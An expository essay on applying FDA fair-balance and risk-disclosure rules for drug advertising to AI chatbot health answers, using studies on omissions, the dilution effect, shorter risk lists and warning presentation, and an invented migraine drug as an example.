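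*First, do NOHARM* (2025) found something similar in cases where a primary care doctor consults a specialist. Across 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools, following the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The benchmark scores decisions about managing a patient, so an omission might be a test that the model failed to recommend, and the 80% figure may not apply to unmentioned risks in answers about drugs.

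Contraindications may be missing because ordinary reference texts mention them less often than uses, not because anyone is trying to hide them. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked how often such texts named three uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs. Wikipedia articles named 20.3% of the uses and 9.8% of the contraindications, and abstracts of medical research showed a similar gap. When they compared uses and contraindications within each drug, so that famous drugs with long articles didn't distort the result, the odds of these texts naming a use were 2.19 times the odds of naming a contraindication. FDA labelling covered both about equally.

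Language models learn from text like this. Rayeed and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024. The largest version scored 18.3 percentage points higher than the smallest on questions about what drugs treat, but only 5 points higher on questions about who must avoid them, where accuracy stayed close to guessing. When the researchers supplied a passage that contained the answer, the models used facts about safety just as well as facts about benefits.

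The largest of those models was much weaker than the systems people now consult, so the near-guessing scores are weak evidence about ChatGPT today. The gap in the source texts may matter more, because a chatbot that searches the web could encounter the same gap. Using FDA labelling for safety questions raised accuracy by 15.8 points when the labelling stated the fact.

Not every study finds these omissions. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions from Thailand, found no incomplete answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. But it had only four questions in each category, and all three chatbots did poorly in some important categories, including medicines for children and dietary supplements.

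Newer models look even better on at least one narrow subject. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* evaluates answers about a wrist injury from chatbots including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, none of them from ChatGPT, and the researchers found no potentially harmful advice. But a wrist injury is much easier to explain in a balanced way than a drug that can cause a heart attack. These studies don't establish how often the best current chatbots omit a serious drug risk.

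### A migraine question answered twice

Suppose there is a migraine drug called Tavomig. According to its approved labelling, about half of patients are pain-free two hours after taking it, compared with one in five who take a placebo. It treats attacks but doesn't prevent them. It narrows blood vessels and in rare cases has caused heart attacks, so people with heart disease, a past stroke or uncontrolled high blood pressure must not take it. It often causes dizziness and tiredness, and taking it on ten or more days a month can make headaches more frequent.

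Someone tells a chatbot that they get migraines about twice a week and that a friend strongly recommends Tavomig, then asks whether it is any good.

An unbalanced answer might read: "Yes, Tavomig is an approved migraine treatment, and it works quickly. Many people are free of pain within two hours and can get on with their day. The tablet melts on your tongue, so you can take it anywhere. Like all medicines, it has some side effects, such as dizziness or tiredness. Your doctor can tell you if it's right for you."

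A balanced answer might read: "About half of the people who take Tavomig are free of pain within two hours, compared with one in five who take a dummy tablet. It won't prevent attacks. It narrows blood vessels, and in rare cases it has caused heart attacks. You shouldn't take it if you have heart disease, have ever had a stroke or have high blood pressure that isn't under control. Does any of that apply to you? Dizziness and tiredness are common. Taking it on ten or more days a month can also give you more headaches, and with two attacks a week you'd be close to that. It's also worth asking a doctor about preventive treatment."

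The balanced answer mentions the dummy tablet because, under the regulation, it is misleading to omit credible information about how much of a result may be a placebo effect. A short checklist covers the other main points.

| Check | Basis | Unbalanced answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it says is true | (e)(5)(i) | Pass | Pass |
| Risks get comparable depth and detail | (e)(5)(ii) | Fail | Pass |
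| It names the most serious risk and who must not take the drug | (e)(5)(iii) | Fail | Pass |
| It emphasises risks that especially affect this reader | (e)(7)(x) | Fail | Pass |
| A reasonable reader would come away with an accurate picture | 2009 draft guidance | Fail | Pass |

The unbalanced answer gets one point out of five, for containing nothing false. The friend's recommendation, the quick relief and the convenient tablet all make the drug seem pleasant and its side effects trivial. The answer gives someone with heart disease no reason to hesitate, other than a routine suggestion to see a doctor.

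Adams's method would rank the unbalanced answer higher because it contains two benefit facts (freedom from pain and getting on with the day) and two risk facts (dizziness and tiredness). The balanced answer has one benefit fact and four risk facts. Training a chatbot to equalise the counts would therefore teach it to give the worse answer.

The balanced answer doesn't suit every question about every drug. Someone who asks only how to store the tablets, for example, doesn't need the whole account. How many risks to name and how best to express the chance of relief are separate problems.

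### When there is no approved label

The Tavomig example was easy to score because the drug's labelling established every fact in advance. A chatbot answering a question about a real prescription drug can often consult real labelling, and the results from Rayeed and colleagues are a good reason to make it do so. But many health questions have no such document, such as whether to try a supplement, change your diet, combine two remedies or wait a week. The chatbot then has to decide for itself which benefits and harms are real before it can balance them.

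Approved labelling also has gaps. Wang and colleagues cite research on new cancer drugs, whose labels left out most of the doubts that the FDA's own reviewers had thought important when deciding on approval. A chatbot that repeated such a label faithfully would sound more certain than the reviewers were.

Using official patient leaflets instead can produce the opposite imbalance. The FDA's Medication Guides, which pharmacies hand out with certain drugs, concentrate on harms. Wang and colleagues cite the guide for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, which lists side effects without describing how likely the drug is to help or how much. Someone who read only a summary of that guide might refuse a treatment they would have accepted after a fuller account.

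### When the user's history changes the answer

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot's answer is written for one person. The regulation partly addresses this difference with its rule about advertisements aimed at selected groups, but even "older patients" is a very broad group compared with a particular user and their medical history.

Suppose the user asking about Tavomig had mentioned a minor stroke earlier in the conversation. The balanced answer would now be a poor one, because it starts with the benefits and leaves the user to notice that one item on a list applies to them. A good answer would begin by telling them not to take the drug, and would be almost entirely about risk.

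Pregnancy changes which warnings an answer about many common medicines needs to include. *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy* reports high median scores for accuracy and safety, but 9% of the answers had critical safety omissions, particularly missing warnings for medicines with known risks in pregnancy. The model is now very old, but the difficulty remains because the same description of a painkiller can be adequate for one person and dangerously incomplete for another.

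The chatbot often won't know which person it is talking to. Many participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues left out information that the models needed. A balanced answer may therefore have to include a question, as the Tavomig answer does, though advertisers have never had to ask one.

Drug advertisers have been able to count on a prescriber. In the FDA's draft guidance, the fact that a drug needs a different dose in people with kidney disease is material for doctors but not for consumers, presumably because a doctor will choose the dose. If someone asks a chatbot how many of their leftover tablets to take, no doctor is choosing the dose, so the warning about kidney disease becomes material to the user.

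### When balance becomes false balance

One question in the *BMJ Open* audit was "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" A chatbot trained to balance its answers might give equal space to the cases for and against vaccination, including claims that researchers have thoroughly refuted. The audit treated that as a fault. According to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, the audit found "hedging language that provided false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims.

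This is a serious objection to telling a chatbot to be balanced, but a weaker one to the drug rule itself. The regulation requires advertisers to balance effectiveness with *true* information about side effects and contraindications, not to balance a drug's supporters with its opponents. For a childhood vaccine, that means giving the documented harms, such as a sore arm, a fever and, rarely, a severe allergic reaction, along with the protection the vaccine gives. The claim that vaccines cause autism doesn't belong among the risks because it isn't true. Since the FDA doesn't expect equal numbers of benefits and risks, a very safe vaccine needs only a short account of its harms.

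Leaving out the real harms would also be a mistake. A parent who is told that a vaccine has no side effects, and whose child then gets a fever, has good reason to distrust the next answer.

A chatbot can also mention a false claim without treating it as one side of a balanced debate. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* reports a modest advantage for two-sided messages in correcting health misinformation. If a parent asks about autism, the chatbot can acknowledge the worry and explain why the evidence doesn't support it, but it shouldn't leave the parent thinking that experts are evenly divided.

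The drug rule avoids false balance largely because the FDA has already reviewed the evidence and approved the labelling. The objection about false balance is stronger outside approved products, and it applies to unproven treatments as much as to proven ones. A person asking about a stem cell treatment for Parkinson's disease may get a list of hoped-for benefits beside a list of risks, as if both had comparable support. In the audit, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. The researchers' choice of questions may explain some of that difference, but chatbots also usually have no approved label to consult for diets and training.

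## How many risks to name

The balanced answer about Tavomig, the invented migraine drug, named four risks. A real drug's labelling may list dozens, and a chatbot has room for all of them. Listing them all would protect the AI company from accusations of hiding something, but in several experiments, people who saw a longer list of side effects rated the drug as less dangerous than people who saw only the worst ones.

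### The dilution effect

Suppose a reader rates a drug's two severe side effects 9 and 8 out of 10 for severity, and its two minor ones 2 and 1. If the reader forms an overall view by adding the ratings, the severe effects alone score 17 and the full list scores 20. Adding is sensible, because a drug that can cause liver damage and headaches is no safer than one that can cause only liver damage. If the reader averages the ratings instead, the severe effects alone score 8.5 and the full list scores 5, so accurately mentioning the two minor effects makes the drug look much milder.

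Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and averaging is the best-supported explanation for it. They first studied it with irrelevant information, for instance in judgements about a suspect's guilt. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested whether minor but relevant information has the same effect. In each experiment, one group was told about a drug's major and minor side effects and another was told about only the major ones. Everyone then rated the severity of the side effects on a seven-point scale. The last column of the table gives the difference between the groups' ratings in standard deviations.

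| Drug and format | People compared | Rating, full list | Rating, major effects only | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, drug facts box | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (invented), short description | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

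The researchers took a real 78-second commercial for Cymbalta, an antidepressant, and cut the three seconds that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. In the print advertisement for Lunesta, a sleeping pill, the major side effects were uncontrollable shaking and problems with attention, and the minor ones were dry mouth and headache. The largest difference came from the drug facts box, a one-page summary of benefits and harms meant to help people choose. For Concerta, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the researchers put the side effects between statements of the drug's benefits, as many commercials do.

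When Sivanathan and Kakkar pooled these results with another experiment, the difference was 0.285 standard deviations, or about a third of a point on the scale. That is far less than simple averaging would predict. Xylopinol's four major side effects were memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts. If people had given every effect equal weight and rated headache and dry mouth 2 each, the overall rating would have dropped from 5.85 to about 4.6, but it dropped only to 5.52. People probably do something like averaging but give the minor effects much less weight.

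In the Concerta experiment, people's ratings of safety are clearer evidence of a mistake than their ratings of seriousness. "How serious are the side effects?" can mean the side effects as a group, and adding a headache does make the group milder. But people who saw the full list also rated the drug as safer to take, which can't be right, because it was the same drug with more side effects.

Inattention doesn't explain the result either. People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the major side effects than those who heard the shortened version (3.18 on average, against 2.78) and still rated them as less severe. Remembering more major effects went with higher severity ratings among people who heard the shortened version, but had no clear link to ratings among those who heard the full one.

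The evidence that dilution makes drugs more appealing is weaker. Sivanathan and Kakkar reported no direct effect on how attractive a drug seemed. They did report an indirect effect, in which the full list lowered severity ratings and people who gave lower ratings tended to like the drug more. But the researchers didn't set how severe each person found the side effects, so other differences between people could explain part of that link.

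The experiments also did not establish which severity rating was correct. A shorter list made people more worried, but some people may have been too worried already. The FDA's *Completed Research Projects* describes a national survey in which some respondents had refused or stopped taking a prescription drug because they saw or heard about its side effects. A chatbot that made everyone more worried would deter some people from taking medicines they need.

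Other researchers have designed experiments that make the mistake easier to see. In one reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), half the participants learned that a drug for high blood pressure might increase the likelihood of cancer. The other half learned that it might also increase the likelihood of dizziness, cold hands and feet, asthma, tremor or insomnia, and they found the drug less threatening. Boston University's *Danger! Danger!* reports that a drug that could cause seizures likewise seemed less threatening when the list of side effects included congestion and fatigue.

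Mourali and Yang (2023), in *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making*, gave people probabilities, so that one medicine was objectively riskier than another. In an example from their slides on the research, *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions*, one medicine has a 30% chance of causing abdominal cramps, and another has the same chance of cramps plus a 1% chance of blurry vision. People tended to judge the second medicine less risky. Across eight studies with 5,152 participants, this kind of misjudgement made people more willing to take the riskier option.

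The mistake disappeared when one side effect was extremely likely, when the task made people use the exact numbers, or when a graph showed the risks adding up. Mourali and Yang think people sort each risk into "high" or "low" and average the categories. If they are right, a chatbot could make the mistake less common by helping people combine the risks, as well as by naming fewer.

Sivanathan and Kakkar found a remedy that doesn't require leaving out any side effects. A third group in the Xylopinol experiment saw all six, with the four major ones in larger, bold red type. They rated the severity at 5.84, almost exactly the same as people who saw only the major effects. But the description contained little besides the side effects, so bold type might help less in a crowded advertisement.

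Moving the major effects to the top may not be enough. In a separate test with about 200 people, listing them before or after the minor effects made no clear difference.

### Shorter lists on television and in print

*Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2018) describes an FDA-funded experiment in which researchers at the FDA and the research firm RTI cut much more than three seconds from the risk statement. They recruited 500 people with depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol. Each person watched one of four versions of a television advertisement for a drug for their condition, with either the original risk statement or only the risks that were serious and that a patient could act on. Half of the versions also said that the list was incomplete.

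*FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the list of risks went from 17 to 8 for Abilify, from 11 to 6 for Lunesta, and from 6 to 4 for Crestor, a cholesterol drug. In all three groups, people who heard the shorter list recalled more of the serious and actionable risks. In the depression and insomnia groups, they were also better at recognising those risks and the drug's benefits in a questionnaire. The cholesterol group showed neither improvement in recognition, perhaps because its list was already short.

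This looks like the opposite of the Cymbalta result, where people with the longer list remembered more of the major effects. But dropping nine of 17 spoken risks leaves a listener with far less to remember than the Cymbalta cut did, which removed only three seconds of minor risks and hardly changed the task. That difference doesn't explain why recall got worse in the Cymbalta experiment, so it would be unwise to assume that a shorter list always improves memory.

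The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2018) argued that the television experiment lacked a like-for-like comparison between the groups and that the differences in recall and comprehension were "exceedingly small". It also objected that the advertisements presented the risks only in audio, when showing them on screen as well is known to help. Public Citizen wanted advertisers to keep all the important risks and make the worst ones more prominent, which is close to what worked for Xylopinol.

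*TV Drug Ads* (2017), in the drug-industry trade publication Pink Sheet, reports that viewers who heard fewer risks said they didn't have enough information. Their complaint was fair, even if they remembered more of what they heard.

Telling viewers that the list of risks was incomplete did not worsen their understanding of the risks and benefits, but many missed the statement. In Betts and colleagues' study, corrected recognition scores for it ranged from 63% to 70%. Viewers who miss it may well think a short list is complete. Long lists can mislead in the same way. Findings from FDA interviews about drug labelling suggested that even doctors might mistake a long list of examples of interacting drugs for a complete one.

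Naming a single risk can also discourage people from looking for the others. The FDA tested very short online advertisements, such as sponsored search links, and found that people were more likely to recognise a drug's substantial risk if the advertisement included it. But among people prompted to pay attention to the text, those who saw a substantial risk were, if anything, less likely to click through to the full account.

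The case for a short list is weaker for print. The FDA had people with an overactive bladder or rheumatoid arthritis read advertisements with long or short safety information, with or without the fuller "brief summary" on a separate page. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. The agency wrote the short version using ideas from its work on television advertisements, according to its *Supporting Statement PART A RAAL 2018* (2018), which describes the planned experiment.

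People looked at the advertisement longer when it included either the long safety information or the brief summary, and in some cases they recalled more risks. Including both made no further difference. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Rx Drug Promo Study Answers $798,000 Question* adds that there was no clear evidence that either affected how risky the drug seemed. It also reports that the FDA's Kathryn Aikin warned that participants' behaviour reflected that of the most attentive consumers. People reading at home may give up on a long list much sooner.

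The difference between television and print makes some sense, because a viewer has to take in each risk before the next one arrives, while a reader can slow down, skip ahead or go back. In another study, the FDA found that people recalled less when spoken risk statements were complex or fast. Most chatbot answers are text, so the print results are probably the better guide to them. An assistant that speaks its answers has more reason to keep the list short.

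### The FDA's 2017 proposal

In August 2017 the FDA asked the public whether most television and radio drug advertisements should mention only the risks that are severe, serious or actionable. Advertisers would add a sentence such as "This is not a full list of risks and side effects." The FDA's *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement* (2017) defines the three terms.

A serious risk is one that may put someone in hospital, cause a lasting disability or birth defect, or need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. A severe risk is a serious risk that threatens life. An actionable risk is one that patients would know about or could recognise, and could act to reduce. For example, someone allergic to the drug can avoid it, and someone whose tongue swells can stop taking it and get help.

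Even for a drug with no such risks, fair balance would require some risk information in an advertisement that discussed effectiveness.

Brennan, a journalist who covers drug regulation, reported on the 53 responses in *Stakeholders Weigh FDA Proposal to Limit Risk Info in DTC Advertisements* (2017). PhRMA, the drug industry's lobbying group, supported a shorter list but wanted it to include only risks that were both serious *and* actionable. It complained that the FDA's proposed "or" would let in risks that patients can do nothing about, as well as less serious ones.

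The choice between "and" and "or" would matter for Tavomig. Its heart risk passes either test, because heart attacks are serious and people with heart disease can avoid the drug. Taking it too often can also cause more headaches. Patients can prevent this by counting the days they take a tablet, but PhRMA's test would leave it out because it wouldn't normally put anyone in hospital. For the user with two attacks a week, the warning about overuse may be the most useful one in the answer.

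PhRMA's test would also leave out a serious harm that occurs without warning and that patients can't make less likely. But someone still deciding whether to start the drug can avoid that harm by not taking it. The FDA's test, with its "or," is better for people at that stage, including many of those who ask a chatbot about a medicine.

It is also hard to decide which risks are actionable. FDA-funded research found that consumers generally agreed with experts about how severe a risk was, but agreed less about whether they could act on it. So when an AI names an actionable risk, it also has to explain what the reader can do about it.

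The FDA also suggested opening the risk list with a sentence indicating how severe the drug's worst risk was. An advertisement might say that a drug can cause "severe, life-threatening reactions", "serious reactions" or just "reactions". The drug manufacturer Eli Lilly objected that these broad categories would group very different drugs together and encourage people to think that every risk on the list affected them equally.

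Aikin, Betts and colleagues later tested the sentences on 1,961 adults, using television advertisements for arthritis, lung cancer and type 2 diabetes drugs (*Consumer responses to framing statements preceding the major risk statement*, 2020). The wording changed how severe the risks seemed and how much people feared them. The researchers concluded that a lead-in about severity may help people judge a drug's risks, especially life-threatening ones, but called for more research on whether people recognise the risks that follow.

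The opening sentence mentioned only reactions, but it also changed how likely people thought the benefits were. That partly supports Lilly's objection. If a chatbot opens with "This drug can be life-threatening," that sentence may affect how the reader sees everything that follows, so it needs to be right for that drug and that person.

The FDA's 2023 rule did not shorten the list of risks. The later plan to end adequate provision would lengthen broadcast advertisements, and experts in RAPS's *Experts* thought the longer advertisements could be hard for many consumers to understand.

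### Choosing risks for one person

Listing only the serious risks doesn't guarantee a short list. The trimmed Abilify advertisement still had eight risks, while an association of managed care pharmacists told the FDA that three to five key points would be best. Advertisers can't easily cut further because any risk they drop may be the one that matters to someone watching, whereas a chatbot has only one person to inform.

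Birth defects count as serious under the FDA's definition, so a commercial for a drug that causes them would have to include that warning for every viewer. If a 70-year-old woman asks a chatbot about her own prescription, it can leave that warning out and use the space to warn her about the risk of a fall. But it must first establish that the prescription is hers and not a pregnant granddaughter's.

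Choosing risks by their relevance to the person can also add some that a general list would omit. The FDA noted in 2023 that consumers are "uniquely positioned" to know which other medicines and supplements they take and what they are allergic to. An advertiser cannot ask them. In 2017 the agency was considering whether broadcast advertisements should mention food and drug interactions and, if so, how to choose which ones.

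Suppose Tavomig interacts badly with 30 other drugs. A commercial could read out all 30, though viewers wouldn't remember them, or tell viewers to discuss their medicines with a doctor. A chatbot can ask, "What else do you take, including supplements and anything you buy without a prescription?" If the user mentions an antifungal tablet that is one of the 30, the chatbot can name that interaction and explain what to do about it, leaving out the other 29 because they would make it harder to notice.

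Asking also avoids a problem the FDA found among visitors to drug companies' websites, some of whom mistook precautions for side effects. "Do not take Tavomig if you have had a stroke" can sound like a warning that the drug causes strokes, while "Have you ever had a stroke?" is harder to misread.

This approach can fail because people leave things out, as they did in the trial by Bean and colleagues. Good questions help, but someone may still not mention a supplement because they don't think of it as a medicine. A chatbot should therefore name the life-threatening risks and the main reasons not to take a drug unless it has good grounds to rule them out. It should also say what it has checked. A user is more likely to remember a third medicine after reading "I looked for interactions with the two medicines you mentioned" than after reading that the list is incomplete.

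The chatbot should still mention the minor effects, because someone who starts a drug without knowing that it often causes nausea may think something has gone badly wrong and stop taking it. The Xylopinol result suggests setting the dangerous effects apart visually and putting the common, mild ones in a separate sentence. If the user wants the full list, the chatbot can give it in the next reply.

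In a long conversation, the chatbot can also repeat a warning. The FDA showed 616 people with seasonal allergies the same advertisement one, two or four times during an hour of television. More viewings improved recall, and risks seemed to need more repetition than benefits, but people still remembered little after four viewings. So it seems reasonable for the chatbot to mention Tavomig's heart risk when the user first asks about the drug and again when they say they are about to take it.

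That experiment repeated specific risks, so it offers little support for putting the same cautious sentence under every reply. If readers average a chatbot's caveats as they seem to average side effects, a routine caveat could even make a serious warning next to it seem milder. This is only a guess, because the experiments tested drug advertisements and descriptions, not chatbot answers.

Simply telling a chatbot to name fewer risks would be the most dangerous way to apply this research. Omissions were already the bigger problem in IatroBench and in the cancer drug answers that Sametinger and colleagues examined. A model that is bad at choosing risks would probably drop some important ones if told to be brief. Developers should first check that the model reliably includes the serious risks and the ones that apply to the user, and then cut the others.

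## Where and how the warning appears

Even a well-chosen warning helps only people who notice it. The FDA regulates how the major statement in a commercial looks and sounds, and has run experiments on both. It also lets advertisers list a drug's other risks outside the commercial, though it plans to stop allowing this for television and radio. AI companies face the same choices, because they can put a warning in the first line of an answer, in its last paragraph, or on a page the user has to click to open.

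### The five standards

The FDA's 2023 rule sets five standards for the major statement. The third and fourth apply only to television.

1. The statement uses consumer-friendly language that people can readily understand.
2. Its volume, articulation and pacing make it at least as easy to understand as the rest of the audio.
3. It appears in speech and text at the same time. The text gives either the key phrases of the narration, word for word, or a full transcript, and stays on screen for about as long as the matching speech.
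4. The size and style of the letters, their contrast with the background and their place on the screen make the text easy to read.
5. No accompanying sounds or images are likely to interfere with understanding it.

A commercial for a blood thinner could meet the first standard by warning of "serious bleeding" instead of "haemorrhagic events". It would break the second if the narrator spoke slowly about preventing strokes and then rushed through the bleeding risk. The second standard only compares the risk statement with the rest of the commercial, so a commercial that was equally unclear throughout would technically meet it, but advertisers want viewers to understand the benefits.

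An inspector could check the timing in the third standard with a stopwatch, but the fifth requires judgement. Companies may still use creative elements during the major statement, including upbeat music, according to Citeline's trade-press report *Rx Drug TV Ads Must Present ‘Major Statement’ Simultaneously*. So the FDA has to decide when music or images interfere with the statement.

The FDA estimated that meeting the rule's standards would cost about $31 million a year, less than 1% of what companies spent on television drug advertising in 2020. The agency described the benefits but didn't quantify them.

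### Text, speech and cheerful pictures

The standards the FDA proposed in 2010 did not include the requirement to combine speech and text. Evidence for it came a year later from the agency's Distraction Study, summarised in the FDA's *Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Distraction on Consumer Understanding* (2011). About 2,000 adults over 40, half of them with high blood pressure, watched a block of four advertisements, including a 75-second commercial for Zintria, a fictional blood pressure drug. The researchers varied what appeared on screen during the commercial's major statement, including the text, the emotional tone of the pictures and how well the pictures matched the risks.

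People understood the risks better when the words appeared on screen as the narrator spoke them. This did not reduce their understanding of the benefits, so the researchers suggested that companies might feel more comfortable making risks prominent. The on-screen words may have helped because people hold what they hear and what they see in partly separate short-term memory stores, and can take in more by using both.

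Cheerful pictures had no detectable effect on how well people understood the risks, although there was some evidence that they influenced feelings about the drug. The researchers suspected that participants hadn't seen a clear difference between the more and less cheerful versions. If so, the experiment barely tested the effect of cheerfulness, and its results don't show that cheerful pictures are harmless. Pictures that illustrated the risks, such as simple animations, made no detectable difference either.

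The FDA kept the standard on interference anyway. The research it cited for the rule includes experiments with background music and an eye-tracking study by Sullivan, Boudewyns and colleagues (2017) on how people attend to, and are distracted from, risk information in drug advertising.

Text also has to be large enough to notice. Paquin, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed about 1,200 adults a commercial for a fictional asthma drug on a television or a tablet (*Bigger Is Better, High Contrast Not So Much*). In one scene, the words "Increased risk of death" appear at the bottom of the screen while a girl practises riding a horse and her parents look on happily. People noticed and remembered larger text better, and small text could make the risks seem smaller relative to the drug's effectiveness.

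Text that contrasted strongly with its background was less noticeable, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They thought other features of the layout might have caused this, so the result doesn't justify low-contrast warnings. The participants who used a television sat alone, five feet from a 46-inch screen, so people half-watching at home probably miss more.

Making one risk prominent can draw attention away from another. Sullivan, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, showed mock websites for two fictional drugs to 1,070 people with acid reflux and 1,055 with high blood pressure. Every site gave the risks in text. Most also had a video, in which either a patient described taking the drug or an animation explained how it worked. Half of these videos mentioned some of the risks.

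People who saw any video were less likely to recognise the risks that appeared only in the text. When the video mentioned risks, people recognised those risks more often, but in some cases they recognised fewer of the others. In the acid reflux group, putting risks in the video had a small effect, raising the number of risks people could recall by 0.14 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person whose video mentioned risks would recall more of them than a randomly chosen person whose video did not only about 54% of the time.

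The videos played automatically, and viewers couldn't pause or mute them. On a real website, where people can skip a video, mentioning risks in it could help even less. Still, the experiment suggests that if a chatbot adds a video or an animated diagram to its answer, the animation should show a drug's risks along with its benefits, because people watching it may pay less attention to the warning underneath. For example, an animation of Tavomig, the invented migraine drug, relieving a headache should also show that the drug narrows blood vessels.

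### How adequate provision works

Adequate provision splits a drug's risks between the commercial and the full labelling. A commercial for Tavomig would have to mention the heart attacks and the people who must not take the drug. A viewer who wanted to know whether Tavomig interacts with their antifungal tablets would have to visit the website, call the phone number, find the print advertisement or ask a doctor.

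In September 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent agency, called this arrangement a loophole. HHS argued in a fact sheet that companies can recite a "vague" statement of major risks and hide other safety information in another place or format, and that this denies patients what they need to make an informed decision.

The department also listed research on the harm that drug advertising does. In one study, among people at low risk, exposure to commercials for statins, which lower cholesterol, raised the odds of being diagnosed with high cholesterol by 16% to 20% and the odds of starting a statin by 16% to 22%. This is a good reason to worry about drug commercials in general, but it doesn't show that those people would have decided differently if the commercials had listed more side effects.

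The adequate provision standard has been in the regulations since 1969, as Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a law firm's alert, points out. The FDA's 1997 guidance explained how to meet it. HHS also described the loophole as something the FDA created in 1997, and promised a return to the earlier rules. The FDA could do that by withdrawing the guidance, whereas deleting the standard would go further.

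### Why critics call the plan a ban

In *Coming Soon*, Levy and Wasserstein (2026), two lawyers who write about FDA regulation, object that using the word "loophole" overlooks the major statement, which already puts the key risks in the commercial. Levy had made a similar complaint when officials announced the plan, saying there had been "a conflation" of the major statement with adequate provision (Regulatory Focus, *FDA cracks down on drugs ads*).

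Levy and Wasserstein also cite the FDA's advice on print advertisements. More than a decade ago, the agency strongly recommended against reprinting the risk sections of a drug's labelling word for word in consumer advertisements. It told companies to focus on the most important risks, for much the same reasons that favour shorter lists elsewhere. The lawyers argue that this advice should apply to broadcasts too, because viewers and listeners can't take their time as readers can.

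They also object to the airtime required, because the brief summary for many drugs runs to several pages. A narrator speaking at 150 words a minute would need ten minutes to read a 1,500-word summary aloud. Jason Cober, lead project manager at the FDA's drug promotion office for 18 years, told RAPS that a drug with very few risks might fit into a standard slot of 30, 60 or 90 seconds, but most would not.

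Drug commercials have already been getting longer. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, reports television-industry figures showing that 80% of prescription drug commercials ran for 45 seconds or more in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68% two years earlier. Companies can evidently pay for some extra seconds, but a ten-minute advertisement would no longer be a commercial in the usual sense.

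The administration says in its notice of the rule that the change "does not constitute a ban or unreasonable imposition" on drug advertising, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). But the FDA expects the rule to cause "a decrease or cessation of product advertising", as quoted in Zywicki's opinion article against the plan, *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026). Levy and Wasserstein report that the agency expects the rule to cost more than $100 million a year, over three times its estimate for the five standards.

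The critics are probably right about the effect if the FDA requires the brief summary in its current form. But Latham & Watkins notes that the agency could instead write a modified version for broadcasts, and nobody can judge how long that would be until the text appears.

As of early December 2026, there was no news that the FDA had published the proposed rule. The government's July agenda scheduled publication for that month, but on 11 November Zywicki described the rule as "still in the early stages". *Plausible Options for a FDA Rulemaking on Rx Adverting*, from the Coalition for Healthcare Communication, an industry group, had reported an earlier target of the first quarter of 2026. After publication, the public typically gets 60 to 90 days to comment. *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*, from the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, gives a target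 of mid-2027 for the final rule. Adequate provision remains in force until the FDA completes the rulemaking.

Even then, the change might not reach most drug advertising. Rijo reports that pharmaceutical advertisers spent $6.9 billion on television in 2025 and $18.7 billion on digital advertising. The FDA plans to change the broadcast regulation, and Latham & Watkins found it unclear how the new rule would apply to social media. The News/Media Alliance notes that digital advertisements also rely on risk information outside the advertisement. A drug company that bought a short sponsored message in a chatbot would presumably also want to put most of the risks behind a link.

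### Whether people read the full information

Sending people to a website informs them only if they read it. Two advertising researchers, Mariea Hoy and Abbey Levenshus, used eye-tracking to see where 29 people with seasonal allergies looked on an allergy drug's website, and for how long. They then interviewed the participants about how much they had read and what they remembered.

FiercePharma's *Those risk disclosures on drug websites?* describes an eye-tracking study in which 80% of participants said they had read at least half of the information. The tracking showed that they had read much less. They concentrated on the drug's benefits, generally ignored the risks and could remember few of them afterwards.

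Hoy thought familiarity was part of the reason. People who knew the condition and its treatments decided the product was "just an allergy drug" and looked only for its benefits. The same people might read more carefully about a cancer drug. The study also had only 29 participants and used one website, so it can't establish how much a typical patient reads.

If people already on the website skip the risks, then telling television viewers to go there won't inform many of them. That supports the officials in the argument about adequate provision. But people who skip most of a page may also stop listening during a long list of side effects, so moving the whole list into the commercial may not inform them either.

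AI companies could find the same gap between what people say and what they do. If a company surveyed its users about whether they read its warnings, they might overstate how often they did. The company would learn more by recording what users opened, or by asking them a question they could answer only if they had understood the warning.

### Placing a warning in an AI answer

Most of the five standards are easy to adapt to a chatbot, as the table shows. Researchers tested the ideas behind them mainly on commercials, so the adapted versions are reasonable starting points for further tests.

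| Standard for commercials | Typed answer | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-friendly language | "Heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction" | The same |
| Risks as easy to understand as the rest | Sentences about risks as short and plain as those about benefits | The same speed and clarity for risks and benefits |
| Speech and text together | Not needed | Key phrases on screen while the voice speaks them |
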